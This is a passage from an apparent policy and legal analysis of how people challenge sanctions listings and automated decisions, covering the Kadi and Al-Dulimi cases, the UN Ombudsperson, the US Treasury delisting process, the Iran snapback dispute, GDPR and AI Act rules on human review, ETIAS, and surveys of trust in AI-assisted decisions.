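The EU froze Kadi's assets for as long as the UN required it. The Commission relisted him before the first annulment took effect, and the EU's procedural rules suspended the second during the appeal. The threat of a conflict still seems to have helped persuade the Security Council to create the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009, 15 months after the first judgment. Other courts and several governments had also been pressing for change.

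The change was slower inside the EU. In a 2014 case brought by Hani Yusef, another listed man, the lower court found that the Commission still considered itself strictly bound by the UN committee's findings. More than four years after the first Kadi judgment, it had not properly examined his case. The judges called its review "formal and artificial in nature".

### Al-Dulimi and other national cases

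The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, dealt with a similar problem in a Swiss case. In 2004 the Swiss government froze the assets of Khalaf Al-Dulimi, an Iraqi, and his company, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case* (2016). A UN committee had listed them under a resolution aimed at Saddam Hussein's former government. In 2006 Switzerland ordered the assets confiscated so that it could transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. The Swiss Federal Court heard Al-Dulimi's challenge but checked only that he and his company were on the UN list and that the assets belonged to them.

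In June 2016 the human rights court found, by 15 votes to 2, that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair hearing. The judgment, which the Swedish legal site lagen.nu reproduces, rests on a presumption that the Security Council does not intend to make states breach human rights. Because the resolution did not expressly forbid courts to review a listing, the court held that Switzerland had been free to allow it. This was a generous reading, since the resolution required states to freeze assets "without delay" and transfer them immediately. Switzerland, France and the United Kingdom all argued that it left states no latitude. But the presumption is useful because it requires the Security Council to say so openly if it wants to prevent courts from reviewing listings.

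The human rights court required a less thorough review than the EU court had in Kadi's case. National judges need only check that a listing is not arbitrary, and they may not second-guess the Security Council's choice of sanctions. For that check, they must be able to get sufficiently precise information, confidentially if necessary. If they can't get it, that is a strong sign that the listing is arbitrary. Al-Dulimi had never explained in detail why his listing was wrong, but that didn't matter, because it wasn't why the Swiss court had refused to examine the listing. He received no compensation.

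The same judgment recounts several cases that show how hard it was to leave a UN list, even with a government's support:

- Belgium supplied the information that put two of its citizens, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, on the list in 2003. A Belgian court ordered the government in 2005 to ask for their removal, which the committee approved only in July 2009.
- The United Kingdom asked the committee in June 2009 to remove a man known in court as HAY, but other states weren't ready to agree. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down the British order that froze his assets, insofar as it gave him no effective remedy.
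- Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, had to live in Canada's embassy in Sudan because Canada treated the UN travel ban as a bar to his return. A Canadian federal court held in 2009 that this violated his right to enter his own country.

In the Belgian case, the government that had supplied the evidence no longer supported the listing, but the names stayed on the list for years. Consensus rules make a mistaken listing hard to remove. The FATF's rules also make mistakes hard to correct when a country's reviewers disagree.

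### The UN Ombudsperson

Any person or group on the ISIL and al-Qaeda list can ask the Ombudsperson for a review, free of charge. The process has four steps:

1. For four months, the Ombudsperson collects information from the governments concerned. The period can be extended, or shortened if the governments that proposed the name don't object to its removal.
2. For another two months, which can also be extended, the Ombudsperson discusses the case with the petitioner, usually including an interview.
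3. The Ombudsperson writes a report for the committee and recommends either keeping or removing the name.
4. If the recommendation is to remove it, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee has finished considering the report. The committee can prevent this only by consensus, or a member can have the case referred to the Security Council, which has 60 days to decide.

The last step, which dates from 2011, reverses the old default, so a single government can no longer keep someone on the list simply by withholding its agreement. It can still take the case to the Council. A name normally stays on the list if the recommendation is to keep it.

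The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. A person who supported al-Qaeda in 1998 but has since broken with it can therefore come off the list. This review is more substantive than the procedural appeals under the Kyoto Protocol and at the Green Climate Fund.

*Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that the office had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024. The committee had decided 102 of them after the full process, granting 71 and refusing 31. Of the other nine, four were pending, four had become unnecessary because the committee had already removed the names, and one had been withdrawn. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025), the committee removed another name after a report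 from the Ombudsperson on 9 June 2025, so at least 72 petitions have succeeded.

A 70% success rate doesn't mean that 70% of the list was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some successful petitioners belonged on the list when the committee first added them. But the list clearly needed checking, since most challenges to it succeeded.

### The Focal Point

The Ombudsperson covers only that one list. People on the UN's other lists, such as those for Libya and North Korea, have to use the Focal Point, an office in the UN Secretariat that opened in 2007. Originally, it did little more than forward a person's request to the governments that had proposed the listing and those of the person's nationality and residence. If they didn't respond, and no committee member recommended delisting, the request counted as rejected. Under the Ombudsperson's procedure, a person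 can be delisted if the committee takes no action.

The Security Council strengthened the office in July 2024 with resolution 2744. The Focal Point can now talk to the petitioner directly, gather information from governments and pass it to the committee. This should at least give the committee the petitioner's account. But the Focal Point still can't recommend an outcome, and the name stays on the list unless the committee agrees to remove it. In Al-Dulimi's case, even the Swiss government had conceded that the old Focal Point did not offer satisfactory protection.

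### Criticisms of the Ombudsperson, and replies

The most basic criticism is that the Ombudsperson is not a judge. The European Court of Justice held in 2013 that, even with the improvements, the UN's procedure didn't guarantee effective judicial protection. The committee can overrule a recommendation, and the Ombudsperson can't force a government to hand over evidence. In the two cases that finished between March and September 2024, seven states did not respond to the office. The office had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information, but many states had no such arrangement with it.

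One reply is that, according to the UN, the committee had never overturned one of the Ombudsperson's recommendations. The Ombudsperson can also end the sanctions everywhere at once, which no court can do. Kadi won twice in Luxembourg, but it took the UN process to free his money outside the EU. The Ombudsperson may be the better choice for a petitioner who mainly wants a bank account, but someone who wants a public finding that the listing was unlawful still needs a court.

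The office's independence is harder to defend. Malanjum spent part of 2024 asking governments to strengthen it. The mandate must be renewed every few years, and the current one ends in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. A reviewer whose job depends on the body under review has a reason to be careful. The 71 removals suggest that the Ombudsperson has not been too timid, but this dependence would matter more if a powerful state strongly opposed a removal. A Cameroonian judge has since replaced Malanjum, according to NEB's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson*.

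The office never publishes the names of unsuccessful petitioners, which protects them but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it treats similar cases alike. It received no new petitions in the six months to September 2024, and Malanjum thinks one reason for the low numbers could be that some listed people don't know the office exists. Of the 111 petitions, 64 came from people with a lawyer.

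Names can come off the sanctions list faster for political reasons than through the Ombudsperson. The Security Council removed Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in November 2025, and the committee removed Al-Nusrah Front, the group he had led, in February 2026 (Security Council Report, 2026). There were sound reasons for this, since other governments needed to deal with him, but people without similar political importance have to wait for the Ombudsperson.

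### Petitions to the US Treasury

The United States has the least generous procedure of the three, and its lists have a wide reach. Allen's *Due Process Boundaries of U.S. Economic Sanctions* cites data from late 2022 showing that the US Treasury maintained more designations than the UN, the EU and the United Kingdom combined. Foreign banks often refuse to deal with anyone on an American list because they fear losing access to the US financial system.

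A listed person can petition the Treasury for removal as often as they like, but the office that listed them decides each petition. In the terms used here, a petition is therefore a request for review, not an appeal. Gordon (2025) explains in *US Treasury Department Blacklisting and the Barriers to Delisting* that the agency sets out its evidence in a memorandum, which petitioners often get only in heavily redacted form. On one page that the government released in a 2019 lawsuit, little was readable except exhibit numbers and a footnote explaining that the Druze are a religious sect.

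Gordon estimates from professional experience that the Treasury has denied about 90% of petitions arguing that a listing lacked a sufficient basis, and has granted none since 2017. There are no public figures to check this against, and lawyers who challenge the Treasury are not neutral. People can also get off the list by showing that their circumstances have changed, so the overall success rate may be higher.

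Judges defer heavily to the Treasury on national security. Foreigners without substantial ties to the United States can't rely on the constitutional right to due process, but they can still ask a court to check whether the agency acted arbitrarily. Allen considers the constitutional protection adequate for Americans and hopes that courts will extend similar standards to foreigners. Gordon is much more pessimistic and points out that the Treasury can immediately put someone who wins a challenge back on the list for a new reason.

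| Route | Who can use it | What the reviewer examines | If those deciding can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Ombudsperson | People and groups on the ISIL and al-Qaeda list | Whether the information supports a listing today | The name comes off if the Ombudsperson recommended it, unless a member refers the case to the Council |
| UN Focal Point | People and groups on other UN lists | Makes no finding; the committee decides | The name stays |
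| EU courts | Anyone an EU measure directly affects | Law, procedure and the evidence for at least one reason | Judges decide by majority |
| US Treasury petition | Anyone on the Treasury's lists | The petition and the agency's own file | The name stays |

### Venezuela's case against the EU

The winners in the cases above were all people or companies. In November 2017 the EU banned the sale to Venezuela of arms and of equipment that its government could use for repression or surveillance. Venezuela asked the EU courts to annul the ban, but the lower court rejected the case in 2019 because the measures applied to European sellers and did not directly change Venezuela's own legal position.

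The Court of Justice disagreed in June 2021, in *Venezuela v Council*. The EU treaty allows any "natural or legal person" to challenge a measure that directly concerns them, and the Court held that a state outside the EU counts as a legal person. It also held that a ban on selling to Venezuela directly concerned Venezuela, even though it could still buy elsewhere. The Court said the EU had to respect the rule of law whether or not Venezuela would let the EU sue in Venezuelan courts.

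The case then went back to the lower court, which dismissed it in September 2023. Venezuela had complained that it had been given no hearing before the ban. The judges replied that the right to be heard protects those targeted by an individual decision and does not apply to a general measure of foreign policy. They also gave the Council of the EU wide discretion in judging the situation in Venezuela, looked only for obvious errors, and found none.

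Venezuela lost its case, but the ruling that it could bring one is still valuable, because any government can now get a reasoned judgment on an EU measure that directly affects it. This might help a country on the European Commission's list of high-risk countries for money laundering, for example. The country would have to act within about two months and show that the measure changes its own legal position and not only the duties of European banks, which could be difficult. It might also get a much shallower review than Kadi did, because the courts examined each allegation against him but largely defer to politicians when a state challenges a general policy.

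In the United States, by contrast, a federal appeals court held in 2002, in a case against Libya, that a foreign state is not a "person" with a constitutional right to due process.

### The disputed return of UN sanctions on Iran

Iran's case shows what happens when a rule produces a decision and nobody has the authority to say whether its conditions were met. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in resolution 2231. The resolution also contained a way to bring them back, known as snapback:

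1. A state that is party to the nuclear deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continues* the lifting of sanctions.
3. If it doesn't, the old sanctions apply again.

Any permanent member can veto the resolution in the second step, so Britain or France could each restore the sanctions alone. This design prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to block the sanctions' return. Snapback isn't quite a trigger as defined earlier, because it starts with a government's accusation rather than a measurement. After that, however, the consequence follows without a further decision.

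Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of enriched uranium, among other things. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four. The three European governments hold that the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

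Iran, Russia and China reject this. They argue that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, so their notification was void. On that view, resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and the last restrictions ended with it. The Europeans reply that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that international inspectors had documented Iran's breaches for years.

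No agreed body can settle this. The Security Council is divided, and its own rule caused the dispute. The Council or the UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would not be binding. An Iranian company can challenge the sanctions that the EU itself has reimposed in the EU courts, and after *Venezuela v Council*, Iran probably could too. But those courts will not decide whether a Security Council resolution is in force.

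The United States had tried and failed to use the same mechanism in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The result in 2020 therefore depended mainly on how many governments accepted the notification, and in 2025 governments again split over whether to apply it, even though automatic rules are supposed to keep the outcome from depending on such disagreements.

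The designers should have named someone to certify that the conditions were met, as Jamaica's catastrophe bond names a calculation agent. The negotiators might have refused, because a certifier could have blocked the Europeans as effectively as a veto. The designers could instead have limited the certifier to checking whether the notifying state was still a party and had completed the earlier steps. That would have settled the dispute over the American attempt in 2020 and at least part of the argument in 2025.

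### If software proposed the names

The documented uses of software in sanctions come after the lists are drawn up, when banks and other firms check their customers against them. There is no publicly documented case of the UN, the EU or the US Treasury letting software choose whom to sanction. The best-known failure involved TransUnion, an American credit agency, whose software compared only first and last names. It marked thousands of people as possible matches with the Treasury's list, and in 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez. His lawsuit covered 8,185 people. In 2021 the US Supreme Court allowed only 1,853 of them to claim damages for the misleading alerts, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any other business.

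One problem with a system that proposed names would be the volume of cases to review. The UN committee decided 102 cases through the Ombudsperson in about 14 years, or about seven a year. If software helped officials add 1,000 names and 5% were wrong, reviewing those 50 mistakes would take about seven years at that pace, and many correctly listed people would apply too. An institution that speeds up listing therefore has to expand its review capacity at the same time, or set an expiry date on each listing so that officials have to justify it again.

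Errors could also spread across lists. Suppose three authorities each list an innocent person by mistake 5% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all three will make the same mistake is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If they all rely on the same software and data, it could be as high as 1 in 20. A bank that saw the name on three lists would think three authorities had confirmed it. This can happen without software. In 2001 Kadi's name went from the American list to the UN and EU lists in a week, and the Commission never saw the evidence. But software could repeat the same mistake for thousands of people, so each listing should record where its evidence came from and whether another list was the source.

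Finally, an official might have a score but no evidence behind it. For example, a model might rate a trading company as 93% similar to known arms smugglers. That number identifies no shipment, date or customer, so the company can't answer it and a judge can't verify it. Under the standard in Kadi's case, it would probably fail for the same reason as the claim about the Albanian firms, even without any law specific to automated decisions. If the software instead led the official to a shipping record of a weapons delivery, the official could cite the record and the company could dispute it. Investigators can reasonably use software to decide where to look, but the evidence for a listing should be sufficient without the score.

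## What the law requires when a machine takes part in the decision

The law is clearer about a decision made without evidence than about one that is supported by evidence but that no human checked. The validity of an unchecked decision depends on whether a rule required the check and whether anybody has the power to enforce that rule.

### Four meanings of "invalid"

Lawyers distinguish four outcomes, and each needs both a rule and a body competent to apply it.

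| Outcome | Effect | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void from the start | The decision never had any legal effect | A rule that makes human judgment a condition of the power, and a body whose finding others accept | A computer-generated tax letter in Australia |
| Annulled by a court | The decision binds until the court sets it aside | A ground for annulment and a court with jurisdiction | The EU's first freeze of Kadi's assets |
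| Valid but wrongful | The decision stands, but the institution owes a remedy | A duty to the affected party and a body that can award the remedy | A loan refusal that stands although the applicant wins damages |
| Valid but not recognised by others | The decision stands, but others refuse to act on it | A rule that lets them refuse and an authority to apply it in each country | A UN listing after Britain's Supreme Court struck down the order freezing the man's assets |

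EU courts treat nearly every defect in a decision as a reason to annul it rather than to declare it non-existent. In 1992 the lower EU court held that a European Commission decision fining plastics producers did not legally exist, partly because the Commission had not properly authenticated the final text. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Commission v BASF* in 1994, holding that EU acts have legal effect until withdrawn or annulled, unless a defect is so obviously grave that no legal order could tolerate it. It still annulled the decision, because authentication was an essential requirement. The Commission adopted the decision again six weeks later.

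If an official should have reviewed a decision and didn't, an EU court would probably take the same approach. The affected party would have to sue in time, and the institution could correct the procedure and reach the same result.

### When a score counts as the decision

The best-known rule on human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human involved, give their side and contest the decision.

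Even the GDPR doesn't require a human to check every automated decision before it takes effect. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a firm can let software refuse an application and have a person review the refusal only if the applicant objects.

A firm might also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, with one company calculating the score and another making the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for lenders. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

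The German court that heard her case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the decision because the lender had made it, and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court had never interpreted Article 22 before.

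This result is sensible because it puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works. But it is unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for this duty to apply. In the European experiment on lending and hiring, the discriminatory model shifted participants' choices even though they often rejected its advice. A bank whose staff behaved this way could plausibly argue that it did not draw strongly on the score, even though the bias had affected its customers.

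The GDPR also has no clause voiding the resulting decision. An affected person can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. The authority can order changes or impose a fine. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the Court's interpretation. The case then went back to the German court, which had to examine whether German law authorised the scoring.

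The reasoning would fit some country scores well, because some lenders apply the IMF and World Bank's debt-risk ratings mechanically, and a lender that knows only the rating can't explain it to the rated government. But even if governments had rights under Article 22, the two institutions could reply that the ratings are not solely automated, since their staff review every one.

### What the affected person can demand to know

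In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation of such a decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

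The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", according to the judgment as quoted by Datenschutz-Notizen, a German data protection blog, so a general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the customer must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The firm doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

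The Court also suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. The customer has a right to such an explanation even for a phone contract of €10 a month. A finance ministry could use the same kind of explanation of its risk rating, but it has no right to one, even when millions of dollars in grants are at stake.

The GDPR right mainly covers solely automated decisions. When an official decides after reading a model's output, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may help instead. Its text, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, entitles the affected person to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, but only if the decision significantly affects the person and no other EU law gives them the same right. An analysis by AlgoSoc,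 a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

### What the human reviewer must be able to do

The strictest European rules on the check itself come from a case about air travel. EU law requires airlines to send passenger data to national police units, which compare it with databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel. A Belgian human rights group, Ligue des droits humains, challenged this. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly:

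- The criteria must be fixed in advance, which rules out a self-learning system that could change them without human involvement.
- An official must individually check every match by non-automated means before the authorities act against the passenger.
- The official needs clear criteria for that check, so that passengers get equal treatment.
- If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the evidence and the criteria behind the match.

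The Court had good reason to insist on a human check. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison had been flagged wrongly. If the police had acted on the matches without checking them, they would have stopped or questioned these people for nothing.

Article 14 of the AI Act is broader but less demanding. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that human overseers can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must confirm each identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a wrong identification can do great harm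 there.

Article 14 regulates how companies build systems and does not give the affected person a right to demand a review. An override button also does not ensure that the person who can use it will notice an error, as the research on bail judges shows.

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists migration among these uses. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply.

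Article 86 still applies from August 2026, as originally planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before then will probably have difficulty.

### Why governments and international organisations mostly fall outside

The GDPR protects natural persons, so a finance ministry can't rely on it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding on a person's benefits, credit or asylum claim, but not rating a country's debt or releasing disaster aid to a government. Many country scores come from fixed formulas, which generally don't count as AI under the Act.

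The AI Act can apply to bodies outside the EU, including international organisations, if their AI output is meant for use in the EU. Article 2(4), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, exempts international organisations only when they use AI for law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its members. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 22* adds that this exemption depends on adequate safeguards for fundamental rights, and that EU and national authorities remain accountable for how they use the output.

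A UN agency that supplied a high-risk assessment of a refugee to an EU government might therefore be legally required to follow the act. The act could be hard to enforce against the agency, because many international organisations are immune from national courts. The refugee would have a better chance against the government that used the assessment. Kadi won in a similar way, by challenging the EU's measure instead of the UN's list.

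The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has drafted a treaty that could extend some of these protections beyond Europe. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to provide remedies and procedural safeguards when AI significantly affects human rights. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists Canada, Israel and Japan among the signatories (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

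The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The Treaty Database recorded its latest change on 29 June 2026 and showed no date for entry into force. Even once in force, the convention will bind the governments that join it, but not the World Bank or the UN.

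| Rule | Main protection | Who benefits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions | Individuals | Applies since 2018 |
| EU passenger data law | Human check of every match | Air passengers | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can override | Individuals, indirectly | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of AI's role in a decision | Affected persons | Applies since 2 August 2026, probably with little effect before December 2027 |
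| Council of Europe convention | Remedies and procedural safeguards | People whose human rights AI affects | Not in force at the end of June 2026 |

### How ETIAS combines software, officials and appeal

The EU has written both a human check and an appeal into the law for its planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS. People from 59 countries who don't need a visa will have to obtain an authorisation before a short visit to any of 30 European countries, according to the Government of the Netherlands. It will cost €20 and be valid for up to three years. The ETIAS Regulation of 2018 sets out these steps:

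1. The traveller fills in an online form. Software compares the answers with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. The rules look for combinations of traits, such as age range, nationality, home city and occupation, that authorities associate with a security, migration or health risk.
2. If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation without human involvement.
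3. If something matches, which the law calls a hit, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, have 12 hours to check whether the hit really concerns this traveller. If it doesn't, the traveller gets the authorisation.
4. If the hit is correct or doubts remain, officials in one of the participating countries examine the application by hand. They normally have to decide within 96 hours of the application, or later if they ask for documents or an interview.
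5. If they refuse, they must tell the traveller which country took the decision, on what ground and how to appeal. The appeal takes place in that country and under its law.

Software alone can grant an authorisation, but only an official can refuse one. This is a good division, because a mistaken approval can still be discovered at the border, while a mistaken refusal may keep someone from a funeral. The law also forbids officials to refuse automatically because of a hit on the screening rules and requires them to assess the individual.

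A 24-year-old hotel worker might match a screening rule because young people from her city have often overstayed. The official would then need to check her own circumstances, such as whether she has a job to return to. If the official refuses her application, the notice has to state the ground, but she couldn't tell from "illegal immigration risk" which trait caused the match. If the court hearing her appeal followed the passenger data judgment, it would need to see the screening rule as well as her file.

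Her government may also have a complaint if the rule is based on border statistics that exaggerate how many of its citizens overstay. Each citizen who is refused can appeal, but the ETIAS Regulation gives the government no appeal against the rule. It would have to persuade the EU through diplomacy or attempt a lawsuit like Venezuela's.

Nobody knows yet how well the checks will work, because ETIAS has not started. The EU had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, but in August the European Commission told Which? that it had yet to set a new date (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). On 17 October there was still no date, and a launch in 2026 looked unlikely, according to *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026).

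The delay could also affect which AI rules apply. Under the amended AI Act, AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases, including ETIAS, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). A high-risk component that entered service after 2 December 2027 would apparently have to comply from its first day. A system that only compares applications with preset rules may not count as AI, so the human check in the ETIAS Regulation is the more dependable protection.

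### What binds the organisations themselves

An international organisation has to follow its founding treaty, whether or not software takes part in a decision. The World Bank's treaty, for example, allows it to consider only economic factors in its decisions. Overriding a score for political reasons could therefore breach the treaty more clearly than accepting the score without review. But if a member government disagrees with the IMF or the World Bank about what the founding treaty means, the organisation's own board decides first, and then its governors.

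Internal rules can be more specific. The IMF and World Bank's rules on debt ratings require staff to justify an override in writing. If staff don't, a government can cite the rules, but it usually can't take the matter to court.

In 2022, the heads of the UN system's organisations endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI. These call for human oversight, including the ability to override a system, and for telling individuals when AI has informed a decision that affects their rights. They are a reasonable basis for an agency's internal rules, but they mostly concern individuals, and no tribunal hears complaints from governments that an agency has ignored the principles.

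In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the general law of responsibility for international organisations in draft articles. Under the articles, an organisation is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations under international law. The articles are not a treaty, and several organisations have disputed parts of them.

Suppose an organisation's model misreads a currency and suspends a $40 million grant for clinics, and no official reviews the result. The organisation can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its staff chose to use the model and carried out the suspension. If an outside firm ran the model for the organisation, the firm would probably count as its agent.

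A breach is harder to show, because no general rule of international law requires a human to review an automated decision about a state. If the grant agreement promised consultation before a suspension and none took place, the organisation has broken an obligation to the government. If only a staff manual required the review, skipping it may not have broken any international obligation, because not every internal rule creates one.

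The remedy then depends on what a proper review would have found. If it would have found the currency error, the organisation should resume the payments and compensate the government for the harm the interruption caused. If the suspension was justified for another reason, the government lost only its chance to object, and an apology or a new decision may be enough.

Finally, the government needs somewhere to bring the claim. The World Bank's standard loan conditions provide for arbitration, but that doesn't help a country that never got a signed loan agreement. A government would have to bring a claim over the OECD's country risk classes against the individual Participants, because the group probably isn't an organisation in the legal sense.

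### Whether a missing review should make a decision void

One argument for treating unreviewed decisions as void is that the law gave the power to a person, so there is no decision unless a person makes it. An Australian court accepted something close to this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had sent Pintarich a computer-generated letter that offered to settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid, but the office then demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The third objected that the legal concept of a decision has to adapt to automation.

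The case supports the argument in principle but also shows its danger. Pintarich lost because the court did not treat the letter as a valid decision, so he could not rely on it. A rule that voids every unreviewed decision would likewise threaten most ETIAS authorisations and any grant approved by software alone.

A stronger argument is that a right to challenge a decision is worthless if no body can hear the challenge. The Italian judge Gaetano Morelli raised a version of this problem at the International Court of Justice in 1962, in a case about UN expenses. National law can treat a defective decision as valid until a court annuls it. Morelli pointed out that nobody had the power to annul the UN's acts, so they could only be valid or void, and concluded that only especially serious defects made them void. On that reasoning, a government with an ordinary complaint about an unreviewed score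 would have to accept the score.

But declaring such decisions void wouldn't solve this problem, because somebody would still have to determine whether a review took place. Without a body to do that, each government would decide for itself, as governments have done over the UN sanctions on Iran. As a result, some banks would freeze an account while others released it.

Review is also hard to define precisely enough for a decision's validity to depend on it. An official who approves 300 scores in an hour has technically reviewed them. If validity depended on a click, institutions would make sure that somebody clicked, and the affected party would be no better off.

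The better general rule is therefore that a missing review is a defect that entitles the affected party to have the decision set aside. A decision should be void only if the law clearly makes human judgment a condition of the power to decide, and even then people who relied on a favourable decision need protection. The institution should have to prove that the review happened, since it holds the records. It should not be allowed to argue that a reviewer would have agreed with the score, unless the result follows from a fixed rule and undisputed data.

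This rule works only if there is a body that can hear the challenge. An organisation that won't create one can instead write into its rules that any unreviewed decision against a country lapses after 30 days unless a named official examines the government's reply and confirms the decision in writing. The decision would be valid until then, so banks and other governments would know what to do, and the affected government wouldn't need a court to end it. The official might still confirm a bad score without much thought, but the government would at least know who confirmed it and have a set of reasons it could dispute.

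## Whether review makes decisions trusted

An official who confirms every score without much thought doesn't make the scores more accurate, but the signature may still reassure people. Supporters of review often argue that it builds trust. That could be true even where review corrects nothing, because "trust" can mean several things:

- belief, when citizens or officials think that a body uses its authority properly;
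- compliance, when a government is willing to do what the body decides;
- trustworthiness, when the body deserves both, because its decisions are mostly sound and it treats those affected fairly.

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) similarly separates people's belief that an organisation uses its authority properly from the moral question of whether it does. An organisation can obtain compliance without either. A government on the FATF's grey list may pass new laws because foreign payments are falling, even if it considers the listing unfair.

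### What people think of decisions that involve AI

In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel each read one of three randomly assigned versions of how the EU divides its annual budget. In the first, EU politicians decided; in the second, an AI system decided alone; and in the third, the AI system made proposals that the politicians then passed. Everyone saw the same chart of the budget, so the way the money was divided could not explain any difference in their answers.

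The table shows how far the two AI versions differed from the version with politicians only, on a five-point scale.

| What participants rated | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part and be heard | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.07 (no clear difference) | −0.35 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.08 (no clear difference) | −0.22 |
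| The participant accepts the decision | +0.03 (no clear difference) | −0.35 |

Participants rated AI lower on results, although the researchers had expected them to rate it higher. Having politicians pass the proposals reversed most of the drop in ratings, except on participation. The budget was identical, though, so participants had no evidence that the politicians had improved anything. The politicians' own process scored only 1.90 out of 5 on participation, so AI lowered a rating that was already poor. The panel was also better educated than the German public, and the AI scenarios were hypothetical.

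Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, built on this design to study a national decision, the choice of sites for wind turbines in Germany. They surveyed 1,205 people in summer 2022. In one version AI proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did. A regional authority gave final approval in both. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower out of 5 on participation, but the two versions did not clearly differ on fairness, expected results or acceptance.

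Planners rarely use citizens' councils, so AI might have done better against an ordinary planning procedure. Because officials approved the sites in both versions, the experiment can't show how much their approval added. Lünich and colleagues also told some participants that energy supply was a matter of national security, but this did not make the AI version more acceptable. Many participants probably saw energy as a security issue already, which may explain the result, but organisations still shouldn't assume that calling a situation an emergency will make people accept an unusual procedure.

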